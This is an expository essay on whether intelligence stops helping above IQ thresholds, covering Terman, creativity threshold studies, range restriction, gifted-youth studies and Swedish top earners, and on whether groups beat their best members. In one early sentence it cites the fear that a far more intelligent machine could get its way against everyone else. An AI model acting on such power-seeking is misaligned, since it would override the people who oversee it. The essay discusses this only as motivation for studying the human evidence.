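# Ability thresholds and team composition: when more intelligence stops helping, and when groups beat exceptional individuals

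## The two questions and the terms they need

For about a century, psychologists have studied how much a person's intelligence determines what they achieve. They have repeatedly asked whether extra intelligence stops helping once someone has enough of it, and whether a group of capable people does better than one exceptional person.

Two cases bear on the questions about individuals and groups, though both are weaker evidence than they appear. As a boy in California, William Shockley scored too low on an intelligence test to enter a study of gifted children. He later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics, and according to Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000), none of the children in the study ever won one. In a psychology class in the early 1930s, five groups of four students tried three puzzles, and 21 of their classmates tried the same puzzles alone. The groups succeeded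 in 8 of their 15 attempts, and the individuals in 5 of their 63.

People who think about artificial intelligence ask these questions because some of them fear that a machine far more intelligent than any human could get its way against everyone else. If intelligence stops helping above some level, or if large, organised groups outperform brilliant individuals, such a machine would be less formidable than its intelligence alone suggests. Applying findings about humans to machines is a separate step in the argument, and it depends on what the human evidence supports.

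### What an IQ score means

Researchers estimate general cognitive ability ("ability" for short) with tests of reasoning, such as IQ tests or the SAT, the American college entrance test. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2018) explains in *Nautilus* that the first IQ scores were quotients. The tester worked out a child's mental age from the tasks the child could do, divided it by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100. A five-year-old who could do the tasks of a typical ten-year-old scored 200.

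Modern IQ tests compare each person with others of the same age. Test-makers set the average at 100 and, on most tests, the standard deviation at 15. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average, which here means between 85 and 115. The bell curve also gives the share of people at or above any score.

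| IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share at or above | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 16% | 1 in 6 |
| 120 | 1.33 | 9% | 1 in 11 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 1 in 740 |

In a country of 100 million adults, about 135,000 have an IQ of 145 or more. The score is a rank that test-makers have turned into a number. Unlike weight, it is not an amount, so it makes no sense to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

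The word "gifted" also covers a wide range of ability. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) point out in *Intellectual Precocity* that the top 1% of people span over a third of the whole range. A test that most bright people can finish without error can't distinguish between the people in this group.

### From Terman to *Outliers*

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, adapted a French intelligence test for American schools in 1916 and used it in the 1920s to look for exceptional children. His assistants searched schools in Los Angeles, San Francisco and the East Bay and found a core group of 643 with IQs of 135 or higher. Adding siblings, children from earlier studies and children recommended by principals brought the total to 1,528 by 1928. Their average IQ, by the old quotient, was 151. Terman wanted to refute the popular belief that bright children were sickly misfits who would burn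 out early. He also believed that heredity alone fixed intelligence, and he campaigned for eugenics.

He and his successors followed the children into old age. Stanford Magazine reports that two-thirds of them earned bachelor's degrees, ten times the national rate, and that the group produced 97 PhDs and 57 medical doctors. In 1954 the group's white-collar men had a median salary of $10,556, against about $5,800 for white-collar men in general. No one in the group won a Nobel or Pulitzer Prize, but two boys Terman had tested and rejected, Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each won the Nobel Prize in Physics. Simonton adds that the men in the group who did well in life had much the same IQs as those who did not.

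The two missed laureates are weak evidence, because Nobel Prizes are so rare that 1,528 children could have had many times the ordinary chance of winning one and still have ended up with none. The similar IQs of the successful and unsuccessful men are more relevant, but Terman ran the study badly. He chose his subjects haphazardly, set up no comparison group, and wrote letters of recommendation for the children he was studying.

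Terman's student Catharine Cox worked in the other direction, and in 1926 she estimated the childhood IQs of 301 eminent historical figures from their biographies. Higher estimates went with greater eminence, though only moderately. She concluded that high intelligence with great persistence would achieve more than the highest intelligence with somewhat less persistence. Her conclusion describes a trade-off between the two traits and leaves open whether intelligence ever stops helping. Simonton also doubts that her figures are comparable with Terman's, because she often based them on rare specialist skills, whereas Terman's test covered ordinary ones such as memory and arithmetic.

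The IQ threshold of 120 comes from research on creativity. The American psychologist J. P. Guilford studied what he called divergent production, the ability to come up with many different ideas. A typical test gives people two minutes to name original uses for an umbrella or a shoe. Guilford wrote that a high IQ did not guarantee a high score on such tests but was "almost a necessary condition" for one. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) traces how later researchers turned this remark into a claim that intelligence and creativity rise together up to about 1.33 standard deviations above average (IQ 120), but not beyond. Guilford looked for such a break in his own data, found none, and rejected the idea, though textbook accounts often credit him with it.

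The threshold theory spread anyway. The author James Clear quotes the neuroscientist Nancy Andreasen, who says that later studies drew the theory from Terman's study and that an IQ of 120 is generally enough for creative genius. Terman's data cannot support that figure, because he recruited his core group from children with IQs of 135 and above and had too few people near 120 to show whether anything changes there. The belief has lasted, and researchers were still testing it in 2026, in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*.

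Two popular books then extended the idea from creativity to success in general. Malcolm Gladwell argued in *Outliers* (2008) that success rises with IQ only up to around 120, and that further points bring no measurable real-world advantage. He cited the British psychologist Liam Hudson, who had written that a scientist with an IQ of 130 is as likely to win a Nobel Prize as one with an IQ of 180. He also cited the psychologist Arthur Jensen, a firm believer in the importance of IQ. Jensen had listed the rough scores people need for each stage of education, ending at about 115 for a college record good enough for graduate school, and had added that personality usually counts for more above this level. Jensen, however, was writing about ordinary careers rather than Nobel Prizes.

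Anders Ericsson came to a similar view from the study of expertise. Herbert Simon and William Chase suggested in 1973 that it takes about ten years of intense work to become an expert at chess, and Ericsson and his colleagues built on their research, according to Scientific American's *The Complexity of Greatness*. In his book *Peak* (2016), he argued that practice explains most of what people take for talent. According to the blog post *Testing for a relationship between innate talent and expertise*, Ericsson held that an IQ of about 110, which a quarter of people reach, is enough to work capably as a scientist, and that a higher IQ brings little or no benefit.

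The supposed threshold is an IQ of 110 for doing science and 120 for creativity and for success in general. Working capably as a scientist is much easier than winning a Nobel Prize, so the two may have different thresholds. Much of the disagreement over who is "smart enough" arises because people have different achievements in mind.

### More is better, or good enough

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, named the two sides. The "more-is-better" hypothesis is that higher ability goes with better performance at every level of ability. The "good-enough" hypothesis is that this is true only up to a threshold, above which greater ability does not improve performance. Gladwell and Ericsson support the good-enough hypothesis. Lubinski and Benbow, who have spent decades following people who scored very high as children,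 support the more-is-better hypothesis. They grant that every important accomplishment takes more than ability, but maintain that greater ability leads to greater achievement.

Many employers and colleges rank applicants by test score and select from the top down. If the good-enough hypothesis is right, they would lose nothing by picking at random from the top half or third. Medical Xpress (2011) raised this option in its report on the paper by Arneson and his co-authors.

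Testing the two hypotheses requires distinguishing a correlation from a slope. A correlation (*r*) measures how closely two things go together across a set of people. It runs from −1 to 1; at 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at 1 every point lies exactly on a rising line. A slope measures how much one thing changes, on average, for each extra unit of the other. If every additional 15 IQ points (one standard deviation) goes with ten more sales a month at a firm, the slope is ten monthly sales per standard deviation of IQ. The correlation is high if each salesperson's figures sit close to that line and low if luck and the quality of the sales territory scatter them widely, but the slope is ten in both cases.

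When researchers express both ability and performance in standard deviations, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the correlation. At *r* = 0.5, people two standard deviations above the mean in ability average one standard deviation above the mean in performance. Individuals will vary widely around that average, because this correlation leaves three-quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

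That is why neither many exceptions nor a weak correlation establishes a threshold. The two hypotheses disagree about the slope at the top of the ability scale. The blog post *Gladwell Was Wrong* describes one way to look for the difference, by dividing the scale into four bands (below −1 standard deviation, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and above 1) and comparing the slopes. If good enough is right and the threshold lies at or below the start of the top band, the line there should be flat. If more is better, the line should still rise, though it may rise less steeply than it does lower down, because that hypothesis allows for diminishing returns, where each further unit helps less than the one before.

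### Groups, their members and a fair comparison

Research on groups began on a separate track. The puzzle-solving students in the opening example were in a social psychology class that Marjorie Shaw studied for a 1932 paper. Lorge and Solomon (1955) describe her three puzzles in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives must cross a river in a boat that holds three, only the husbands can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her own husband is present. In the second, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross in a boat that holds two, and cannibals may never outnumber missionaries. In the third, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of three discs from one place to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Shaw concluded that groups could expect far more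 correct solutions than individuals, and she attributed this to how members interacted.

Lorge and Solomon saw a simpler explanation. A group of four has four chances of containing somebody who can solve the puzzle. If one person solves it with probability *P*, that person fails with probability 1 − *P*, and all *k* members of a group fail with probability (1 − *P*)^*k*. The chance that the group contains at least one solver is therefore

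*P*(group) = 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*

Three of the 21 lone students (14%) solved the jealous-husbands puzzle, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups of four will solve it. Three of Shaw's five groups did. Two of the 21 solved the Tower of Hanoi, so the formula predicts 33% for groups, and two of the five groups solved it. With so few groups, these differences between prediction and result could easily be chance. The formula fits the missionaries puzzle less well, because none of the lone students solved it and three of the five groups did. About one student in five would have to be able to solve it alone for the formula to predict that result.

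To explain that gap, Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model, in which a puzzle has stages. If one member solves the first stage and another solves the second, the group can succeed even though no member could have solved the puzzle alone. With plausible proportions of people able to solve different stages, the model came close to Shaw's results on all three puzzles. But Lorge and Solomon chose some of those proportions to fit her results, so the model shows only that pooling could explain them.

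Their objection matters well beyond Shaw's class, because "groups beat individuals" can mean that a group beats its average member or that it beats its best one. A group can beat its average member by adopting the answer of someone better than average. To beat its best member, it has to produce something that no member would have produced alone. To tell these apart, researchers compare real groups with nominal groups, which are sets of the same number of people who worked alone and were pooled only on paper. *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) used a comparison of this kind. People working alone or in groups of two to five tried to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers, and the researchers compared groups of each size with the best of an equal number of individuals.

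Suppose four people working alone (a nominal group) score 40, 50, 60 and 90 on a test, and a real group of four similar people scores 75. The real group beats the nominal group's average of 60 but not its best member, so someone could truthfully report either that groups outperform individuals or that the best individual outperforms the group. The best member of a small group also may not be exceptional. If researchers draw four people at random from the population, the highest IQ among them will on average be about 115, so a group that beats its best member may still do much worse than someone with an IQ of 145.

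## What an ability threshold is, and how data can imitate one

The claim that intelligence stops helping above some level is a claim about the shape of a curve. Picture a graph with ability along the bottom and the average outcome up the side. Up to some level of ability, *k*, each extra point of ability goes with *b* extra points of outcome. Above *k* the slope may change to a new value, *b′*:

outcome = *a* + *b* × ability (up to *k*)

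outcome = *a* + *b* × *k* + *b′* × (ability − *k*) (above *k*)

The shape depends on *b′*. Suppose people with an IQ of 100 average 50 points on some measure of achievement, and the average rises by half a point per IQ point until IQ 120. After that, four things could happen.

| Shape | Slope above IQ 120 | Average at IQ 120 | At IQ 130 | At IQ 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.5, as before | 60 | 65 | 70 |
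| Diminishing returns | 0.1, smaller but positive | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Threshold | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Inverted U | −0.1 | 60 | 59 | 58 |

Diminishing returns usually set in gradually, so two straight line segments only approximate them. In an inverted U, extra ability does harm beyond some point. Czerwinski (2025) cites several large studies with signs of this pattern, where higher intelligence went with better mental health up to a point and worse mental health after that. One was a study of bipolar disorder in more than a million Swedish men.

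In this example, diminishing returns and a threshold differ by only two points at IQ 140. Individuals usually vary around the average by much more than that, so telling the two apart requires many people with very high IQ scores.

Creativity researchers also use the word "threshold" loosely. Weiss and colleagues note that in some versions of the hypothesis the relationship between intelligence and creativity disappears above the threshold, while in others it only weakens. Under the looser version, diminishing returns count as a threshold, and some of the published support for thresholds shows only diminishing returns.

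A necessary condition differs from a threshold because it limits the best results without fixing the average. If high intelligence is necessary for high creativity but does not guarantee it, people of low intelligence all score low on creativity, while people of high intelligence score anywhere from low to high. On a graph of creativity against intelligence, the points fill a triangle. Suppose creativity scores at each level of intelligence are spread evenly between zero and a ceiling, and the ceiling rises in a straight line. The average is then always half the ceiling, so it also rises in a straight line, and there is no threshold.

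Guilford found no break in his own data, but Weiss and colleagues report that 20 of his 25 plots for tasks involving the meaning of words were triangular. In a triangular plot, outcomes spread out more as ability rises, so the correlation weakens towards the top even though the slope stays the same. A researcher who looks only at correlations will wrongly conclude that intelligence has started to matter less.

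### Four false plateaus

Range restriction is the best known. A correlation depends on how much people differ in ability as well as on how much ability matters, so it falls when researchers study a narrow slice of people. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the slice is

*r*(slice) = *r* × *u* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*² × *u*²)

where *r* is the correlation in the whole population and *u* is the standard deviation of ability in the slice, divided by the standard deviation in the population. The CBU statistics Wiki, which a brain-research unit in Cambridge runs, gives the same relationship in reverse, for estimating the full correlation from a restricted one.

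On a bell curve, the top 1% of people begin at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Their average is 2.67 and their standard deviation is only 0.311. A population correlation of 0.50 therefore becomes

0.50 × 0.311 / √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.0968) ≈ 0.18

The slope has not changed, so someone with an IQ of 150 should still outperform someone with an IQ of 135 by half a standard deviation on average, the same gap as between IQs of 115 and 100. But in a sample of 50 people with IQs this high, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and roughly three out of four studies of that size would miss the relationship.

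A low ceiling on the outcome measure flattens the curve in the data. Suppose the correlation is again 0.50, but the measure cannot record anything better than one standard deviation above average, so the top sixth of people all get full marks. Going from average ability to one standard deviation above it then appears to improve the outcome by 0.40 standard deviations, and going from two to three appears to improve it by 0.19. The true gain is 0.50 in both cases.

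An ability test with a low ceiling gives the same top score to people who differ in ability. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, point out that 1,700 pupils in the high school class of 2017 got a perfect SAT score, and over 2,000 did a year later. One remedy is to give the SAT, which most people take at 16 to 18, to bright children of 12 or 13, few of whom come near the top score.

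Selection can be more misleading than range restriction, because it can change the slope as well as the correlation. Height helps in basketball, yet Kell and Wai cite studies of professionals in which taller players did no better, or even slightly worse. A short man reaches the professional leagues only if he is unusually quick or accurate, so shorter professionals tend to be better than taller ones in these other ways.

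Selective admission can make ability look much less important than it is. Suppose a college adds up each applicant's ability and persistence, both in standard deviations, and admits the top tenth. The two traits are unrelated among applicants but correlate at about −0.71 among admitted students, since anyone with modest ability needed a lot of persistence to get in. Suppose also that performance at college is the sum of the two traits. If the college admitted everyone, each extra standard deviation of ability would go with one extra point of performance. Among the students it actually admits, the figure is about 0.29. A dean could easily conclude that ability hardly matters once a student is good enough to be admitted, although between two equally persistent students, an extra standard deviation of ability still goes with one extra point of performance.

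People also read the relationship backwards. Terman selected children by ability and tracked what they achieved, whereas Cox selected people who had achieved a great deal and estimated their ability. Kell and Wai treat both designs as legitimate, but the averages from the two designs mean different things. Suppose ability and some achievement correlate at 0.4. The top 1% of achievers average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean in achievement, so in ability they average only 0.4 × 2.67, or about 1.07 standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of 116.

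With the same correlation, a person with an IQ of 145 has about an 11% chance of being among the top 1% of achievers, compared with about 2% for a person with an IQ of 116. The achievers' average is as low as 116 because many more people have IQs near 116 than near 145, so that average doesn't show that an IQ of 116 is enough.

### Creativity as the test case

Psychologists have looked for a threshold in creativity for more than fifty years. The traditional method is to divide people at IQ 120, calculate the correlation between intelligence and creativity in each group, and check whether it is weaker in the higher-IQ group.

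This test can suggest a threshold even when the relationship is a straight line. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* cites a 2021 analysis of 112 studies that found a correlation of 0.25 between the two. If that figure holds for the whole population and the relationship is linear, range restriction alone produces a correlation of about 0.21 below IQ 120 and 0.10 above it. Weiss and colleagues add that the upper group is usually small, and that few tests have enough hard questions to distinguish its members. They also object that there is no theoretical reason to choose 120, so researchers can try different dividing lines until one appears to show a threshold.

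With segmented regression, researchers don't have to choose the cutoff in advance. A computer tries many possible breakpoints, fits two straight lines that meet at each one, and checks whether their slopes differ by more than chance would explain. Emanuel Jauk and his colleagues applied the method to creativity in 2013. *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen, 2019) describes how they recruited people through a local newspaper and a university mailing list. The participants thought up unusual uses for a can, a hairdryer and a knife, and answered questions such as "What can make noise?" Four students rated the originality of their ideas.

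Among the 297 participants, the breakpoint depended on what Jauk's team measured. It was about IQ 85 for the number of ideas, about 100 for a modest standard of originality, and about 120, the famous figure, for producing many original ideas. The team also asked participants what they had achieved in eight fields, from literature to cooking, and found no threshold on this measure, the closest of the four to real accomplishment.

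Sorjonen noticed in the graphs that a few participants had measured IQs of about 60, which is surprising in people who answered an advertisement on a university mailing list. Perhaps they had come for the money and made little effort. To see how such participants would affect the results, Sorjonen simulated thousands of studies. Each simulated person had a true IQ and a true level of creativity, and the simulation multiplied both by a number between 0 and 1 to represent how much low motivation, illness or trouble with the language lowered that person's scores.

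In one run, the true IQ and true creativity of 400 simulated people were essentially uncorrelated. But their measured scores correlated at 0.31, and segmented regression found a significant break at IQ 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above. Low motivation caused this by pulling down measured scores on both tests. Unmotivated people with low true scores landed in the bottom left corner of the graph, where they tilted the line upwards, while those with high true scores landed in the crowded middle and blended in. When low motivation didn't distort the scores, fewer than 5% of simulated studies showed a false threshold.

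The simulation shows that a threshold can arise this way, but it doesn't show that Jauk's did. This explanation does fit his pattern of results. Thinking up uses for a hairdryer takes effort, while reporting past work on a questionnaire takes very little, so unmotivated people would distort the first measure much more than the second.

Weiss and colleagues looked for a break in the relationship between intelligence and creativity in two existing datasets, one covering 456 Austrians aged 13 to 20 and the other 438 adults aged 18 to 49. The correlation was 0.19 in the younger group and 0.27 in the older one. Segmented regression showed no significant break in either group, and the scatter around the line was even. They also fitted a model repeatedly at different levels of intelligence and found no systematic change. They concluded that psychologists should abandon the idea of a threshold.

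That claim is stronger than their own data can support. Only 47 people in one sample and 43 in the other scored above IQ 120, so the margin of error on the slope above that score is more than twice the slope itself. Their data could not have shown whether the line keeps rising or goes flat. Their review of nine earlier studies is better evidence. Five had reported thresholds, at levels ranging from IQ 85 to IQ 120, and four had found none. Two of those four had deliberately recruited many gifted pupils, so they had far more people in the range where the threshold is supposed to be.

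### The newest studies

*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, from June 2026, largely solves the problem of having too few participants with high IQs. It covers 9,358 students aged 6 to 20 in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, about half of them with IQs of 120 or more. The students took a test of abstract reasoning and listed as many uses as they could for everyday objects. The researchers counted the uses without judging their originality.

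There was no significant break at IQ 120, and the best-fitting break was at 102. Ten extra IQ points went with about one extra use below that break and a little over a quarter of one above it. The article presents this as support for the threshold hypothesis, but the slope is still positive above the break, which means diminishing returns rather than a threshold. The evidence for a bend is also not strong, because the bent line beat the straight one by only about two points on a standard score that weighs a model's fit against its complexity, where strong evidence is a gap of six or more. A line with its break at 120 scored worse than the straight one.

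Several other methods put the bend in the same place, so there is probably some flattening in these data. The bend shifts with age, from about 110 in children under ten to about 95 in those aged 17 and over, which makes a universal cut-off unlikely. The recorded IQs go down to 40. A child who reasons at that level is unlikely to enter a programme for the gifted, so some of the lowest scores may come from children who were ill or not trying. As in Sorjonen's simulation, such children would steepen the line at the bottom and make the rest look flat by comparison.

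*A Study of Saudi Gifted Students* covered 3,843 pupils between 2021 and 2023 and found a break at IQ 118, much closer to the traditional figure. But the pupils were all promising, gifted or exceptionally gifted, so it is hard to say where a break would fall among pupils in general, or whether there would be one.

In *Unravelling the tapestry*, Repeykova, Kharkhurin and Yagolkovskiy (2025) tested 53 students at a leading Russian university and 53 at one in the United Arab Emirates, and found that students with higher reasoning scores tended to score lower on creativity. Selection could be part of the reason, since neither university admits a cross-section of the public. Combining the two samples probably also contributed, because the Russian students scored higher on creativity and the Emirates students higher on reasoning. Pooling two such groups produces a negative correlation even if there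 is none within either group.

They also reported breakpoints at IQ 128 for the Russian students and 100 for those in the Emirates. Only nine Russian students scored above 128 and four students in the Emirates scored below 100, and the researchers advise caution. Some later work nonetheless treats these two numbers as a sign that the threshold varies between cultures.

### Is intelligence necessary for creativity?

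Guilford's original idea has held up rather better than the threshold others derived from it. In 2016 the management researcher Jan Dul published necessary condition analysis, a method for examining the empty corner of the graph, where people of low intelligence and high creativity would be, instead of the average. The analyst draws a ceiling over the points and measures how much of the graph lies above it.

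Karwowski, Dul and colleagues (2016), in *Is creativity without intelligence possible?*, applied necessary condition analysis to eight studies with 12,255 people, using various tests of intelligence and creativity. Consistently fewer people combined low intelligence with high creativity than would be expected if intelligence were unnecessary. They considered the evidence for a threshold mixed, but found clear evidence that intelligence is a necessary condition for creativity.

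In a follow-up, *Intelligence in childhood and creative achievements in middle-age*, Karwowski, Kaufman and colleagues (2017) measured creativity by achievements instead of test scores. They compared the intelligence of children in Warsaw with what they had done by the age of 52. According to *Third NCA study replicates the finding that intelligence is necessary for creativity*, a notice from Dul's research institute, ERIM, 1,594 of them had taken the intelligence tests at age 11 and 255 at age 13. Ordinary correlations and segmented regression gave ambiguous results, but high creative achievement was unlikely among those who had scored low as children. This was truer of science, invention and writing than of cooking, dance or music.

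Any positive correlation leaves the corner sparse, so a sparse corner does not by itself show that intelligence is indispensable. Weiss and colleagues object that the method does not account for sampling error and that a few unusual people can shift the ceiling a long way. Sorjonen adds that skewed scores alone can produce a strong result, when most people do well on the intelligence test and only a few do well on the creativity test. It is safe to conclude from these studies that creative people of low intelligence are rare, but not that creativity is impossible without intelligence. Neither claim implies that extra intelligence stops helping.

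Extra intelligence may help some people more than others. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* (2019) reports on 1,276 people in the United States who took reasoning and personality tests and listed their creative achievements. Intelligence predicted achievement more strongly among people high in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and an interest in ideas and art. A sample that mixes more and less open people averages the stronger relationship with the weaker one, which can make intelligence look less useful than it is for the more open people.

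## Whether very high ability still improves results

Creativity studies rarely include enough people with high IQs to show whether more ability still helps at that level. Studies of grades, work and income are far larger, and some have followed people for decades. In nearly all of them, results keep improving with ability up to the highest level the tests can measure. The main exception is among men in Sweden with top incomes.

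### Grades, jobs and later life

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, who named the "more-is-better" and "good-enough" hypotheses, tested them on four large data sets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* describes the data. The largest set included the SAT scores and first-year grades of more than 150,000 students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006. In another, the US Army tested recruits and later assessed how well more than 5,000 of them did their jobs. The other two linked high school test scores to college grades.

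In all four datasets, average performance rose with test scores throughout the range. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* reports that the relationship was usually stronger at the top than at the bottom. Sackett concluded that a scholarship committee has good reason to prefer an applicant in the 99th percentile to one in the 98th.

Some of that steepening could come from admissions. In the earlier example of a college that admits applicants on ability plus persistence, the less able students who get in are more persistent, which raises performance at the low end of the line. Among admitted students, an extra standard deviation of ability goes with about 0.1 extra points of performance near the applicants' average, 0.4 at two standard deviations above it and 0.7 at three, although the true figure is 1 throughout. Admissions of this kind can make a straight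 line look steeper at the top, but because they lower the slope everywhere, they can't make a real plateau look like a rise.

First-year grades and army jobs are modest tests of what a very able person can do. Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked at a much wider range of outcomes, including education, income, health, depression and well-being. They used four long-running studies that measured the ability of representative groups of young people in the United States and Britain and recorded how their lives went. The studies covered 48,558 people in total, with data going back to 1957.

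A straight line explained between 0.2% and 26% of the variation, depending on the outcome (correlations of about 0.04 to 0.5). Letting the line bend explained only another 0.1% on average. Nearly all the bends were negligible or did not reappear in other cohorts or later surveys. Brown and his co-authors found no threshold and no harm from high ability.

The 0.1% figure is good evidence against a plateau in the outcomes most closely tied to ability, but weak evidence against one in the rest. Suppose ability stopped helping at IQ 120. For an outcome that correlates with ability at 0.5, a bent line would then explain about 0.7 percentage points more of the variation than a straight one, several times the average that Brown's team found. At a correlation of 0.2, it would explain only about 0.1 points more, because just 9% of people score above 120 and they have little influence on the overall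 fit.

*Understanding the functional form of the relationship*, a more specialised study, compared people's childhood ability with their finances as adults and did find some curved relationships. People of average ability had the most debt, and those at either end of the range had the least. Savings rose faster and faster with ability, though this pattern was no longer significant after adjusting for income. For financial stress, a straight line fitted best. The departures from a straight line were mostly at the extremes, and none of the results showed a plateau at high ability.

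### A threshold at work

One study seems to show that ability stops mattering at work above a surprisingly low level. For *What is the relationship between IQ and job performance?*, an article on the website Clearer Thinking, Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) asked 686 people to rate themselves as employees on 31 statements, such as "I always get my work done on time." These ratings correlated with IQ at 0.18 overall. The correlation was 0.46 among people with IQs below 92 and close to zero above that level.

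Splitting people by IQ weakens correlations through range restriction, so some of this was to be expected. If the relationship were a straight line with an overall correlation of 0.18, and IQs followed the usual bell curve, the three groups would look like this:

| IQ | Correlation expected from a straight line | Correlation found |
|---|---|---|
| Below 92 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 92 to 108 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
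| Above 108 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The middle group matches the prediction exactly. The top group probably had about 200 people, too few to tell a correlation of 0.04 from one of 0.09. Only the bottom group clearly departs from the prediction, with a correlation far higher than a straight line would produce.

Careless answers are one possible reason. Some of the statements describe good employees and others bad ones, so someone who clicks at random gets a middling rating and also does badly on the IQ test, while most people probably rate themselves well. A few such participants could create a strong correlation at the bottom without changing the rest of the graph, much as unmotivated people did in Sorjonen's simulation. The researchers do not report a check that would settle this.

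Even without that problem, self-ratings are a poor measure of performance, because people who are good at their jobs may hold themselves to higher standards. Erceg and his co-authors cite a 2022 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) in which the correlation between IQ and job performance was 0.31, well above their own figure.

*Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* also examined other outcomes, and the job result was the only notable exception. For high school grades, the correlation was −0.02 in the lowest group, 0.12 in the middle and 0.20 in the highest. The correlations for income followed the same order but were all below 0.1. The three researchers conclude that IQ's importance is not limited to people below average.

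### Inside the top 1%

A representative sample of the population contains few exceptionally able people. Of the 48,558 people in Brown's four cohorts, about 1,100 would have IQs of 130 or more, and about 65 would have IQs of 145 or more. To find out whether ability still matters at that level, researchers have to seek such people out.

Lubinski and Benbow's Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has given the SAT since 1972 to children aged 13 or younger, few of whom reach its top score. A maths score of 500 out of 800 at that age used to put a child in the top 1 in 200, and a score of 700 in the top 1 in 10,000.

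Ability varies widely within the top 1%. IQ scores cluster around the average and thin out toward the extremes, so the middle 1% of people all fall within half an IQ point of one another, while the top 1% starts at an IQ of 135 and has no fixed upper limit. In a population as large as that of the United States, the lowest and highest scores would be about 13 and 187. The top 1% would then cover 30% of the range, close to the "over one third" that Lubinski and Benbow give.

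They divided more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1% of ability, into quarters by their combined maths and verbal scores at 13. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have rare accomplishments, such as a doctorate, a scientific or literary publication, a patent or an income in the top 5%. The bottom quarter still did much better than the general public. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) followed 1,975 participants for 20 years and included tenure at a top-50 American university among the outcomes. Lubinski and Benbow count that study as further evidence that more ability is better.

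Among people with the same level of degree, those with higher maths scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (2008) found this in a sample of 1,586 people from the top 1%, whether their highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. The difference is therefore not just a result of high scorers getting into doctoral programmes and receiving more training. Lubinski and Benbow add that the quality of the university did not explain it either.

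However, people with the same degree may have had different opportunities. Lubinski and Benbow report that participants who were accelerated through school, for example by taking advanced courses early, went on to produce more than equally able peers who were not. If the highest scorers were also accelerated more, some of their later success is due to the acceleration. Scores predict achievement even within the top 1%, but it is less certain how much of the difference is caused by ability itself.

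The differences are also much larger in relative terms than in absolute terms. Lubinski and Benbow give results for two groups whose maths or verbal scores put them in the top 1 in 10,000. One came from their own study and the other from a talent search at Duke University.

| Accomplishment | Duke group (259 people) | Precocious youth group (320 people) | General public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 37% | 44% | under 2% |
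| At least one patent | 9% | 15% | 1% |
| Tenure at a research-intensive university | 4.3% | 7.5% | – |
| At least one book | 2% | 3% | – |

These people were 9 to 15 times as likely as the general public to hold a patent, yet at least 85% of them had none. A modest correlation between ability and inventiveness is enough to produce both facts. If both traits followed a bell curve and correlated at about 0.3, around one in eight people at this level would be among the 1% who hold patents. Most would have no patent, even though average inventiveness would rise at the same rate across the whole range of ability.

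Achievement also depends on more than one kind of ability. Lubinski and Benbow describe 563 participants who had also taken tests of spatial ability, the capacity to picture and turn shapes in the mind. Of these, 160 had a patent or a refereed publication by the age of 48. Maths and verbal scores explained 10.5% of the variation in the kind of creative work these 160 had done, and adding spatial ability raised the figure to 18%. In *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences*, Park (2007) found that overall ability contributed to how much 2,409 people achieved, while the balance between maths and verbal ability helped to predict whether they did so in science or in literature. A single IQ score does not capture these differences, so it understates how much ability contributes.

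The participants also varied widely in how many hours they worked and how many they would be willing to work in an ideal job. In another group Lubinski and Benbow describe, 12% of the 677 precocious children had become eminent in their careers by age 50.

### Top incomes in Sweden and Finland

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men once took an ability test for military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Ability and wages were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, an IQ of about 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Average ability also levelled off in the most prestigious occupations,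 though less clearly.

The three sociologists had expected this, because they think that at the top, social background and early advantages that compound matter more than ability. Linköping University (2023) concluded from their work that people with extraordinary wages are no more deserving, at least in cognitive ability, than people who earn half as much.

The modest average is to be expected, as in the earlier example where the top 1% of achievers had an average IQ of 116. But it is surprising that average ability in Sweden hardly changed between the 90th and 99th percentiles of wages. If ability and wages had a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.4, average ability would have risen from 0.5 to 0.9 standard deviations above the mean.

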